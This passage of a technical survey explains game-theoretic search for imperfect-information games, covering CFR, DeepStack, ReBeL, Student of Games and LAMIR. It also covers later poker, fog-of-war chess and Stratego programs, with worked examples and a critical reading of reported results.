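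A public belief state adds a probability distribution over each player's information states. Brown and colleagues explain why this is enough to plan with, using a card game in which two players each get one of 52 cards but only a referee sees them. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks the action for the real card using those probabilities. Everyone can then update the odds of every card with Bayes' rule. The new game is strategically identical to the original, but nobody knows anything that the others don't. However, each position now includes 104 probabilities, and each move consists of 156.

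The referee game assumes that every player knows the others' strategies. This is reasonable when a program plays against itself, but a real opponent doesn't announce its strategy, so the program needs a separate method for playing against one.

All these programs aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least the value of the game, a fixed amount, on average against any opponent. Such a strategy has to conceal private information, which matters for safety as well as for poker.

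A strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the equilibrium result when the opponent plays the best reply to it. In the betting example, the caller gets two thirds of a chip per hand at equilibrium. If it always calls, the bettor's best reply is never to bluff, and the caller gets half a chip, one sixth of a chip less than at equilibrium. If it always folds, the bettor always bets, and the caller gets nothing. Schmid and colleagues average this loss over both players' roles.

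This definition assumes a fixed strategy, but a search program recomputes its strategy at every decision, and the result can depend on earlier searches. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), therefore defines a sound search as one that achieves the value of the game, on average, against any opponent. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) distinguishes several senses in which a search can agree with equilibrium play, and notes that the same degree of agreement can give a different worst-case result when information is hidden. For example, two searches may each find part of an equilibrium, but if the parts belong to different equilibria, the combined strategy can be poor.

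### Regret matching and CFR

SoG finds equilibria with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which builds on a simpler method called regret matching. According to Neller and Lanctot's *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013), Hart and Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000. After each round, a player calculates how much better each action would have done than its current strategy and adds the difference to that action's running total. In the next round, the player uses only the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

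In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. A player starts by choosing each action with probability one third, and the opponent plays rock. The player's average result is 0. Rock would have earned 0, paper +1 and scissors −1, so the regrets are 0, +1 and −1. Only paper has a positive total regret, so the player's next strategy is to always play paper.

Suppose the opponent now plays scissors. Paper earns −1, while rock would have earned +1 and scissors 0, so the new regrets are +2 for rock, 0 for paper and +1 for scissors. The totals become 2, 1 and 0, so the player next chooses rock two thirds of the time and paper one third.

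The strategy keeps changing in this way, and the one used in any single round may be easy to beat. But Nebel and Mattmüller state in *Game Theory* that if both players of a zero-sum game use regret matching, their average strategies over many rounds converge to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the average probability of each move tends to one third.

CFR applies regret matching separately at every information state of a longer game. For an information state s and an action a, it computes

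r(s, a) = v(s, a) − Σ_b π(s, b) · v(s, b)

where π is the player's current strategy, the sum runs over all available actions, and v is the counterfactual value. This value weights each possible result by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to it, as though the player had done everything to get there. Leaving out the player's own probability means that it can still learn about situations it currently avoids.

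In the betting example with a bettor who always bluffs, calling has a counterfactual value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1, and folding has a value of 0. A caller who starts by doing each half the time gets 0.5, so the regrets are +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding, and it calls every time in the next round. The bettor then regrets bluffing and stops, which makes calling unattractive. Over many rounds, the players' average strategies settle at bluffing with a third of weak hands and calling two thirds of the time.

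The exploitability of the average strategy falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it can take four times as many rounds. SoG uses a variant called regret-matching⁺, which resets negative totals to zero after each round. In the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors would start the second round at 0 instead of −1, and the next strategy would be one half rock, one quarter paper and one quarter scissors. SoG also gives later rounds more weight in the average.

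### Re-solving and DeepStack

CFR in its basic form works through the entire game, which is impossible for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player poker game on which most of this research focuses. Each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards appear on the table, and players may bet any amount they have. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Earlier programs solved a simplified game of about 10¹⁴ situations and applied the solution to the full game. Moravčík and colleagues report that a program designed to find weaknesses beat four such programs by more than 3,000 milli big blinds per hand. A milli big blind is a thousandth of the big blind, a forced bet at the start of a hand. A player who folded every hand would lose only 750 milli big blinds per hand.

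A program could instead search from the current position, as chess programs do, but it would need beliefs about what the opponent holds. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors one after the other, and the second cannot see the first player's choice. A program playing second runs CFR and estimates that the opponent plays rock with probability 0.334 and paper and scissors with probability 0.333 each. If it treats these estimates as exact and computes the best reply, it will play paper every time to gain 0.001 on average. An opponent who knows the program can then play scissors and win every round. Brown and colleagues call this unsafe search.

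Safe re-solving avoids this by storing the value the opponent could expect with each private holding under the previous solution. Here that value is 0 for rock, paper and scissors. The program then solves a modified game in which the opponent, for each holding, can either stop and take the stored value or play on. Let r, p and s be the program's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. An opponent who chose rock expects s − p, one who chose paper expects r − s, and one who chose scissors expects p − r. If any of these is above 0, the opponent plays on and gains. To prevent this, the program needs s ≤ p, r ≤ s and p ≤ r, which is possible only if all three probabilities are equal.

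DeepStack, a poker program introduced by Moravčík and colleagues, re-solves at every decision. Between decisions it keeps only the opponent's counterfactual values and the probabilities of its own possible hands. After its own move, it updates both from its latest solution. After the opponent's move, neither needs to change, so DeepStack never has to guess the opponent's strategy.

DeepStack also looks ahead only to a limited depth, beyond which a neural network estimates the values. The network takes both players' hand probabilities as input and returns a value for every hand. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations. They proved that the exploitability stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's error, T is the number of solving iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. But to decide within five seconds, DeepStack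 considers only a few bet sizes, and they acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds.

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players from 17 countries and won by 492 milli big blinds per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Eleven of the players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The program that had found large weaknesses in earlier poker software found none in DeepStack, although this method cannot rule them out.

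### ReBeL and learning from self-play

DeepStack trained on random situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Their program, ReBeL, trains its network on public belief states that come up when it plays against itself. In a simplified form of hold'em, this self-play network worked, but a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

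Against real opponents, ReBeL runs the same search as in training, stops at a randomly chosen iteration of CFR, and assumes that everyone was playing that iteration's strategies, instead of using remembered values to constrain the search. The strategies from a single iteration may be one-sided, such as always playing rock, but the average over the random choices approximates an equilibrium. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 165 milli big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69 for the estimate.

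To keep its guarantee, ReBeL must use the same search during play as in training. This is a drawback for general play because AlphaZero gains a lot of strength from searching longer in matches than in training. Schmid and colleagues wanted SoG to be able to search longer in matches too.

### Growing-tree CFR

Student of Games (SoG) combines DeepStack's re-solving and ReBeL's self-play with an uneven search tree like AlphaZero's. Its search algorithm, growing-tree CFR, starts with the current public belief state and the public states that can follow it, then alternates between two phases.

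In the regret phase, the program runs CFR on the tree it has so far. It uses the current strategies to calculate the players' beliefs at every node, working from the top down. At the leaves, the network estimates the counterfactual values for those beliefs. The program passes these values back up the tree and updates the regrets at every information state.

In the expansion phase, Student of Games adds new public states to the tree. It samples an information state from the current beliefs and a full game state consistent with it, then follows a path down the tree until it reaches a public state that has not been added yet. It chooses each move along the path from an equal mix of PUCT and CFR's average strategy. Like determinisation, this phase samples the hidden cards, but the sample affects only where the tree grows, and the regret phase still covers every possible hand.

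SoG adds one child node at a time to its search tree in chess and Go, because a single good move is enough, but adds all of them at once in poker and Scotland Yard, because the best strategy may mix several moves.

In the notation SoG(s, c), s is the total number of expansion simulations and c is the number per regret update. In poker, SoG(10, 0.01) means ten expansions, with 100 regret updates before each. The strongest chess version, SoG(60000, 10), expands the tree ten times per update. Because each update visits the whole tree, running time grows with the square of the number of rounds. In games with hidden information, the network must also re-evaluate every leaf each round, since the beliefs there have changed.

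### The network and sound self-play

The counterfactual value-and-policy network takes a public belief state and returns a value for every information state of both players and move probabilities for every information state of the player to move. In hold'em, the input includes the probabilities of all 1,326 two-card hands for each player. In Scotland Yard, the input includes the probabilities of the fugitive's 199 possible positions. Student of Games uses one network for a whole game, whereas DeepStack used separate networks for different stages of a hand.

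During training, SoG plays against itself and re-solves at every decision. Schmid and colleagues call this sound self-play because every search must be consistent with the earlier searches in the same game. The strategies from these searches become the training targets for the policy.

For Go, SoG takes its value targets from the final result of the game, as AlphaZero does. For chess, poker and Scotland Yard, it saves some of the belief states that the network evaluated during a search and later solves each of them with a new growing-tree search to get the targets. It also saves a few of the belief states that these new searches produce, so that the network also learns about positions that never come up in its own games.

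Schmid and colleagues argue that this process eventually reaches the correct values if the program has enough memory to store every answer exactly. The program first learns the values of positions one step from the end of the game, and the correct values then spread back to earlier positions. A neural network stores its answers only approximately, so this argument does not prove that the actual training converges.

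| | DeepStack | ReBeL | SoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training positions | Random poker situations | Its own games | Its own games and searches |
| Search tree | Fixed depth | Fixed depth | Grows unevenly |
| Method during play | Safe re-solving | Training search with a random stopping point | Safe re-solving |
| Games tested | Hold'em | Hold'em, Liar's Dice | Chess, Go, hold'em, Scotland Yard |

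DeepStack can take its stored values directly from the previous search because poker players take turns and see each other's bets. In Scotland Yard, the previous search tree may not include the current public state, so SoG starts from the closest earlier state in that tree and connects it to the current state with a single branch.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers one search. Let T be the number of rounds, Fₜ the number of leaves that the network evaluates in round t, and ε the network's error at a leaf. Let N be the number of a player's information states in the interior of the final tree, U the largest possible difference in value between two strategies, and A the largest number of actions at any information state. The player's total regret is then at most

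Σₜ Fₜ · ε + N · U · √(A · T)

provided that the program never removes a public state from the tree. Dividing by T gives the average regret per round. The second part shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the network's error remains however long the search runs.

The second theorem covers a whole game, in which SoG solves once at the start and re-solves D times. If F and N are now upper limits for all the search trees, the exploitability is at most

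(5D + 2) · (F · ε + N · U · √(A / T))

The guarantee also requires that the program never removes public states and that each search runs for T rounds. The limit on error grows in proportion to the length of the game, because errors add up from one search to the next rather than multiplying. Both theorems assume a two-player zero-sum game.

The theorem shows that exploitability falls as the network and the search improve, but its formula is not useful for calculating how well SoG plays. With 24 decisions in a game, D is 23 and the multiplier is 117. If the tree had 100 leaves and the error were 0.01, the limit on exploitability would be at least 117, although the worst result in a game of Scotland Yard is −1. Exploitability has to be measured in experiments.

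Two of SoG's practical settings also weaken the guarantee. Schmid and colleagues claim a guarantee for a finite amount of search only when the program adds all children of a node. SoG doesn't do this in chess and Go, so it is sound there only in the limit. In poker, it considers only a few bet sizes, and the same shortcut meant that DeepStack's theorem did not apply to the full game.

The meaning of ε also depends on which opponent strategies a value estimate is compared with. Schmid and colleagues count an estimate as good if it fits some nearly optimal strategy, whereas DeepStack's theorem compared it only with exactly optimal ones. Suppose a player in matching pennies, who wins if the two coins match, has chosen heads with probability 0.501. The opponent's exact best reply is always tails, which makes heads worth −1 and tails +1, so a network that returns 0 for both is far off by DeepStack's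 standard. The same estimate is good by the newer standard because 0 is correct against an opponent who plays both sides equally, and that opponent gives up only 0.002 compared with the best reply.

### Results in small games

Exploitability can be computed exactly only in small games, so Schmid and colleagues measured it in Leduc poker and on a small Scotland Yard map with two detectives and five rounds. In both games, exploitability fell quickly with training, and longer searches reduced it further, as the theorems suggest. They repeated each measurement with 50 random seeds.

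They also trained three standard learning programs without search on Leduc poker. The best reached an exploitability of 78 milli big blinds per hand, much lower than the 465 of information set MCTS, so search that ignores game theory can do worse than no search. The other two programs ended at about 900 and 1,300.

### Results in chess and Go

For chess, Schmid and colleagues ran a tournament with 200 games between each pair of programs and converted the results to Elo ratings, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. They set the weakest setting of Stockfish 8, an old version without a neural network, at zero. With 60,000 simulations each, SoG reached +420 and AlphaZero reached +592. Stockfish reached +382 with four processor threads and one second per move, and +530 with sixteen threads and four seconds. Based on these ratings, SoG would score about 27% against AlphaZero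 with equal simulations.

The gap between SoG and AlphaZero is much wider in Go. With 16,000 simulations, SoG was rated +1,970 and AlphaZero +3,139, on a scale where the program GNU Go is zero. Even a version of AlphaZero with an eighth of the full training was stronger than SoG, at +2,088. SoG was still far ahead of Pachi, an older Go program, which was rated +869.

SoG won 2 of 400 Go games against AlphaZero, which used 8,000 simulations, half as many as SoG. Schmid and colleagues give no error bars, but a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.1% to 1.8% for the true winning rate. They estimate that SoG plays Go at the level of a top amateur and possibly a professional. No people played against it, so the estimate depends on the ratings of other programs.

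The Student of Games paper attributes the gap to MCTS being more efficient than CFR in games without hidden information, and describes it as a tradeoff for generality. This is plausible, since each regret update revisits the whole tree, but the paper does not test other explanations, such as differences in training.

### Results in poker and Scotland Yard

In hold'em, SoG beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program, by 7 ± 3 milli big blinds per hand (0.7 chips, with a big blind of 100) over 3.1 million hands. Schmid and colleagues describe the ± 3 as a 95% confidence interval in their main text but as one standard error in a table. The true margin is probably between 4 and 10 if the main text is right, and between about 1 and 13 if the table is. SoG was ahead either way, but by much less than the 50 milli big blinds per hand that professionals consider sizable.

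ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 ± 5, and Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack, had beaten Slumbot by 176 ± 44. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate papers, but SoG does not appear to be the strongest poker program of its kind. SoG also beat the program that looks for weaknesses by 434 ± 9. That program had beaten an earlier version of Slumbot by 522 ± 50.

In Scotland Yard, the detectives have 24 rounds to catch the fugitive, Mr. X. He shows his position only in certain rounds, and in the others the detectives see just whether he took a taxi, a bus or the subway. Unlike in poker, the hidden information depends on the players' own moves, and a good plan can take many rounds. SoG played against PimBot, which uses MCTS with determinisation and rules of thumb for the game.

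SoG, using 400 simulations, won 55% of its games against PimBot using 10 million. Schmid and colleagues played 2,000 games for each comparison, swapping the programs' roles halfway through, which gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 57%. PimBot was no stronger with 10 million simulations than with 1 million, so a lack of search probably wasn't what limited it. Comparing simulation counts also exaggerates SoG's efficiency, because each SoG simulation takes far more computation than a PimBot simulation.

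### Where SoG stops

SoG's network learns values and move probabilities, but its search uses a simulator with the given rules to determine which states and observations follow each move. SoG therefore extends AlphaZero, rather than MuZero, to hidden information. Learning the rules of such a game as well is a separate problem. SoG's poker results also don't show that it could handle chance events whose probabilities it had to learn, because poker cards come from a known deck.

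Student of Games' guarantee depends on the restriction to two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average if the others change theirs. When players have some interests in common, as in a negotiation, there may be several equilibria, and a player who follows one may do badly against a player who follows another. Schmid and colleagues say it is unclear how effective equilibrium strategies would be outside two-player zero-sum games.

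SoG also has to list every information state in a public state. There are 1,326 hands in hold'em and 199 positions in Scotland Yard, but in a game where each player hides the identities of dozens of pieces, the list would be far too long. Brown and colleagues report the same limit for ReBeL, and name Recon Chess, a chess variant in which players share very little information, as a game it can't handle. Schmid and colleagues suggest having a network propose a sample of likely states instead. Later programs for fog-of-war chess and Stratego had to handle hidden information on this larger scale. One of them is Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (2026).

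Large numbers of actions are also a problem for SoG. No-limit hold'em allows up to 20,000 actions at a decision. Schmid and colleagues write in the main text that SoG reduces these to 4 or 5, but their supplement lists only three: fold, check or call, and a single bet size. SoG draws that size at random between half the pot and the whole pot at the start of each hand. Schmid and colleagues would prefer a general method that learns which actions to consider. Sampled MuZero's method of drawing actions from the policy is an obvious candidate, but its theorem concerns improving one player's policy and doesn't show that the result would be hard to exploit.

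## Learning the model of a game with private information

Student of Games needs a simulator to work out which states and observations can follow each move. MuZero does without one in games where no player has private information. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) combines the two approaches in an algorithm called LAMIR (Learned Abstract Model for Imperfect-information Reasoning), which learns a model of a game with private information and searches it with CFR instead of MCTS. This required changing most of MuZero's design.

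### Why MuZero's recipe does not carry over

MuZero encodes a player's observations as one latent state and searches forward from it. In poker, the observations include the player's own cards, so the search would cover only situations in which the player holds those cards. Kubíček and Lisý give the example of a player with two kings. CFR computes strategies for both players at once, and in this search the opponent would only ever face two kings. CFR would therefore give the opponent a strategy for playing against two kings, as though the opponent could see them.

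The betting game from the previous section, with its pot of two chips, shows what goes wrong if the bettor searches only the hand it really has. When that hand is weak, the caller in the search always calls, because calling wins three chips. Every bluff therefore loses in the search, so the bettor never bluffs. A real caller who notices this can fold to every bet, and the bettor then earns an average of 1 chip per hand, compared with 4/3 for the equilibrium strategy.

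A correct search has to include every hand that the bettor could hold given what the caller knows, even one the bettor knows it doesn't have. In general, it has to cover the whole public state.

Two smaller parts of MuZero also fail. Its value network gives one number for each latent state, but with private information the value depends on what the players believe. MuZero also relies on the policy prior to keep its search away from illegal moves. CFR normally starts by giving every action it considers the same probability, so the model has to predict which actions are legal.

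### What LAMIR's model learns

LAMIR's model has three functions. They work with each player's information states:

- The representation function Λ takes one player's information state and returns a latent state for that player.
- The dynamics function Υ takes both players' latent states and both players' actions. It returns the next latent state for each player, the reward, and a prediction of whether the game is over.
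- The legal-actions function Γ takes a player's latent state and returns the actions that player may choose.

Both players act at every step. Games with alternating turns also fit this scheme if the waiting player makes a dummy move.

For training, the program plays a complete game and records both players' information states, legal actions, moves and rewards. It starts from each moment t of the game, applies Λ to both information states, and then applies Υ repeatedly with the moves that really followed. MuZero unrolls its model for five steps, while LAMIR continues to the end of the game. The loss is

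L_model = Σₜ [ Σᵢ L_legal + Σₖ ( L_end + L_reward + Σᵢ ‖ŝᵢ − Λ(sᵢ)‖² ) ]

where i stands for the two players and k counts the steps ahead. The first three terms measure errors in the predicted legal actions, the end of the game and the reward. In the last term, ŝᵢ is the latent state that Υ predicted for player i, and sᵢ is the information state that player really reached. EfficientZero's consistency loss compares predicted and real states in a similar way. LAMIR needs this comparison for both players, so its training data must contain both players' private views.

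### Grouping information states

When a public state contains billions of information states, CFR cannot go through them all, even with a perfect model. LAMIR therefore learns to represent each player's information states by a fixed number L of groups.

One network takes the public state and returns L latent states for each player, one for each group. A second network takes a real information state and gives a probability for each group, and the program assigns the information state to the most likely group. The dynamics and legal-actions functions then work with the groups.

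The program also needs to measure how similar information states are. Kubíček and Lisý describe each state by a list of numbers, κ, and test three versions of it. The simplest encodes only the legal actions. The second adds the action probabilities from a policy network that LAMIR trains alongside the model, and the third adds the player's past actions.

The policy network learns by Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a self-play method that changes the reward to keep training stable and does not search. DeepMind based its program DeepNash on RNaD. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached human-expert level in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. DeepNash's developers left out search because they considered the number of possible arrangements too large.

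LAMIR learns the groups by a form of clustering. Each group j has a predicted description κ̂ⱼ, and every information state s from the recorded games adds this to the loss:

Σⱼ wⱼ · ‖κ̂ⱼ − κ(s)‖², with wⱼ ∝ exp(−γ · ‖κ̂ⱼ − κ(s)‖²)

The weights w make nearby groups move more than distant ones. With γ = 1, as in the experiments, two groups at squared distances of 0.1 and 2 from an information state have weights of 0.87 and 0.13. Over many games, the descriptions settle near the most common kinds of information state.

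In an early version, when there were more groups than information states, several groups could represent the same state. The dynamics network sometimes gave these duplicates different futures, which revealed information that the player should not have had. Kubíček and Lisý fixed this mainly by adding a loss that pushes groups apart when they get too close.

### How LAMIR searches

LAMIR re-solves at every decision, as DeepStack and Student of Games do. It builds a tree from the groups in the current public state, runs 1,000 rounds of CFR, and samples an action from the strategy of the group that contains its actual information state. The values from this search constrain the next one.

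In the experiments, the tree went only one step deep. With 20 groups for each player, there are 400 possible pairs of groups. If each player has up to 15 actions, one step leads to at most 400 × 225 = 90,000 positions. Doubling either the number of groups or the number of actions for each player would quadruple this maximum.

Student of Games gives its value network the players' beliefs. LAMIR avoids this, because training such a network would need a second phase after the model has learned the groups. Instead, when the search reaches its depth limit, LAMIR lets each player choose among ten ways to continue play. The ten options are variations on the RNaD policy, taken from the main directions in which that policy changed during training. The value network returns a 10 × 10 table of results, one for each pair of choices, and CFR treats the choice as one more move. The opponent in the search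 can therefore respond to a plan by changing how it plays later, but only in ten ways.

### Results in small and large games

Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability in two small bidding games. In Goofspiel, each player has cards numbered from 1 to N and secretly bids one of them for each prize card. The higher bid wins the prize, and in this version the players learn who won but not what the other player bid. The prizes come in a fixed order, so the game involves no chance. In Oshi-Zumo, players bid coins to push a wrestler toward the opponent's edge of the board.

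The largest public state has 30 information states per player in five-card Goofspiel and 625 in the version of Oshi-Zumo they used. They trained LAMIR with ten random seeds for each setting. With enough groups, its strategies were less exploitable than RNaD's after the same number of training games, for all three versions of κ. But in five-card Goofspiel, grouping by the RNaD strategy without the legal actions gave worse results than plain RNaD.

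With 30 groups and the players' past actions in κ, LAMIR gave each information state in Goofspiel its own group. Some exploitability remained, which Kubíček and Lisý attribute mainly to errors in the predicted rewards. In Oshi-Zumo, five groups based on legal actions represented all 625 information states without loss, probably because a player's legal bids show how many coins are left and little else about the past matters.

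For the larger games, they played LAMIR against RNaD in Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards. Some decisions in these games have over 10¹⁸ states consistent with what both players know. LAMIR used 20 groups, and both programs trained on 3 million games. The table gives LAMIR's win rate for two ways of grouping:

| Grouping by | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
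| RNaD strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

LAMIR won more than half of its games in every setting, but the 80% figure comes from only one. The reported error margins of about 0.3 percentage points are roughly what chance would produce over 100,000 games, so they do not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Kubíček and Lisý trained LAMIR only three times per setting.

The 80% result with legal actions is also surprisingly good, because in Goofspiel the legal actions are just the cards left in a player's hand and leave out what the player has learned about the opponent. Suppose a player wins the first round and loses the second. If the player bid 5 and then 3, the opponent's first card was below 5 and the second above 3. If the player bid 3 and then 5, the opponent's first card was below 3 and the second above 5. The player has the same cards left either way, but knows more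 about the opponent's hand in the second case. Tests on smaller versions of Goofspiel confirmed that legal actions are not enough for the best grouping.

The opponent in these matches was also limited. Each RNaD network trained for about a day on one graphics processor and did not search during play, while LAMIR did. The results show that search in a learned model improves on a policy trained for the same number of games, but they do not show how exploitable LAMIR is in large games.

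### What LAMIR still needs

Kubíček and Lisý suggest that LAMIR could learn to play a commercial video game without access to its source code. This is possible if the program can play both sides and so record both players' private views. Someone must also specify which observations are public. If the program could learn only from its own matches against people, its records would lack the opponents' private views. In poker, for instance, players who fold do not show their cards.

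LAMIR's dynamics function returns one outcome for each pair of actions, so it can't model chance events. Kubíček and Lisý applied it to Leduc poker by using the real rules to deal the public card. Each player has six possible cards in Leduc, and LAMIR beat RNaD even with the cards in five groups. Three groups should have been enough, because suits don't affect the result, but performance got worse with three, so the clustering had not found the best grouping.

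Grouping also makes a player in the simplified game forget things it once knew, because two information states in the same group may have come from different groups. CFR's convergence guarantee assumes that players never forget, but it still holds for certain kinds of forgetting. LAMIR's groups qualify if each public observation depends only on earlier public information and the current actions. Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo meet this condition, but Stratego does not, because the public result of a battle depends on the hidden identities of the pieces. Kubíček and Lisý also used this condition to make the dynamics network easier to train, so their results may not carry over to games that don't meet it.

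### Treating hidden cards as chance

A simpler approach is to keep MuZero's tree and treat hidden cards as random outcomes. The pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero has settings for Leduc poker that do this. The approach avoids the main flaw of determinisation if the tree branches on a card only when the player gets to see it, because the player's earlier moves then cannot depend on that card.

However, opponents react to the player, unlike dice. In the betting game, suppose the caller's model has learned from past games that 24% of bets are bluffs. Calling is then worth 0.24 × 3 − 0.76 × 1 = −0.04 chips, so the search always selects folding. If the model's figure were 26%, calling would be worth +0.04 chips, and the search would always select calling. The caller's equilibrium strategy, by contrast, is to call two times out of three.

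If the program trains by playing itself and the caller always folds, the bettor will learn to always bluff. The caller's model will then learn that half of all bets are bluffs, the caller will switch to always calling, and bluffing will become unprofitable. Plain self-play can repeat this cycle indefinitely, whereas CFR's average strategy converges to the equilibrium.

### SkyNet and outcome prediction

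*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) also keeps MuZero's search but changes its training. The network is trained to predict which player will win and how the players will rank, as well as MuZero's usual targets. This is meant to make the latent state keep whatever hidden information affects the outcome. The network also receives an input indicating which player's point of view to take.

Haile tested SkyNet on Skyjo, a card game in which players try to finish with the lowest total in a grid of mostly face-down cards. After 125 training rounds, SkyNet won 36% of 1,000 games against plain MuZero. After 1,000 rounds, it won 75.3%. Against simple rule-based opponents, it won 72% of games on average, compared with 46.6% for MuZero.

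To see whether the latent states contained hidden information, Haile trained simple linear models to estimate the total of the opponent's face-down cards from those states. The estimates explained about 17% of the variation in that total for SkyNet, while those for plain MuZero were worse than always guessing the average. So SkyNet's latent states contain a little information about the hidden cards. Haile describes the method as a way to improve the latent states, not as planning with explicit beliefs.

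Skyjo is also a weak test of planning against private information. Neither player knows the face-down cards, even those in their own grid, and a card drawn from the deck goes face up right after the decision about it. The players know nearly the same things, so there is little to bluff about. Treating the hidden cards as chance would be reasonable in this game, though it would not solve poker. Haile proposes this change as future work, with the network predicting the odds of each face-down card.

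It is also unclear which part of SkyNet helped. Haile switched off the point-of-view signal in a trained network, and the full version won 81% of games against the altered one. But a network trained with the signal could be expected to play badly without it, so the test does not show that MuZero needed it. Separate training runs with only the signal or only the extra predictions would help answer this, but Haile did not have time for them.

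### Fog-of-war chess with given rules

Programs that know the rules have advanced much further. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, which plays fog-of-war chess. In this variant, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. A player often has to consider a million possible positions. The number of positions consistent with the players' shared knowledge can reach 10¹⁸, far too many for the methods used in poker.

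Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits its own observations and samples at most a few hundred of them for its search. It also has to consider what the opponent might believe, but only to a limited depth. It drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. A position that Obscuro has ruled out stays in the search if the opponent might not know that it has, so Obscuro can still bluff. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the dropped positions can sometimes matter, so the search has no general guarantee of finding an equilibrium.

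The rest of the search resembles the growing-tree CFR of Student of Games. Obscuro evaluates new positions with Stockfish 14, as though both players could see the whole board, rather than with a value network trained for the game. It then randomizes among at most three moves, or picks a single move if randomizing seems risky.

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program, which Zhang and Sandholm had also built. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength, and beat the top-ranked player 16–4 at three minutes per side plus two seconds per move. It ran on ordinary consumer hardware. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares, the program lost badly to the full version but still scored 55% against the previous best program. Better search therefore accounts for part of the advance,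 but Obscuro also benefits from the game's close resemblance to ordinary chess.

### Stratego with search at play time

Stratego has over 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, so a program cannot list them as Obscuro lists chess positions. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced Ataraxos in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. After training a policy and value network by self-play, they trained a separate belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen. The simulator records the true pieces during self-play, and these serve as the training labels.

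At each turn, Ataraxos draws likely arrangements from the belief network, plays out candidate moves under each one, and averages the results. It then treats the results as new training data and makes one small update to its strategy for the current decision, rather than choosing the move with the best average. In the betting game, an estimate that calling is worth +0.04 chips would raise the probability of calling a little above two thirds, whereas a search that takes the best option would always call.

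Sokota and colleagues also limit the size of the updates during self-play and keep the policy from changing too sharply, to prevent the circling described above. They start with large steps and strong limits on the policy, and reduce both as training goes on.

Over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer could study its play between games, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These results are good evidence that Ataraxos is strong, but 60 games cannot show how much a specialist opponent could exploit it. The belief network also learned from Ataraxos's own games, so its predictions could be poor against someone who arranges pieces in unusual ways.

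Training Ataraxos cost under $8,000 at 2025 rental prices, while reproducing DeepNash would cost several million, according to the French news article *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* in Clubic. Sokota and colleagues attribute the low cost partly to a simulator that runs millions of state updates per second. They used the same methods for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Ataraxos beat the best earlier programs in both, although the theory behind Student of Games covers only two-player zero-sum games.

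*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also relied on a fast simulator, which runs at over 40 million frames per second on one processor. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Sokota and colleagues expect their own approach to work for many other decisions, but only where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

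## Where learned models go wrong, and what search does with the errors

The best Stratego and Generals.io programs trained in fast, exact simulators, while MuZero and the systems built on it search with learned models that are partly wrong. A search looks for the action with the highest predicted value, and a model error can raise that value as easily as a real advantage can. The damage depends on what the model gets wrong and how far the search moves from the situations in the training data.

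### What a value-equivalent model has to get right

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies, so it can be wrong about everything else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a formal definition. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state:

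T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

Here a is an action drawn from π, and s′ is the state that follows it. The result is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted number that v gives to the next state. Let T̃_π be the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

T̃_π[v] = T_π[v] for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

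Each added policy or function rules out more models. With 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. Four suitably different policies and five functions reduce this to at most 200. Using ten functions instead of five leaves only the true transitions.

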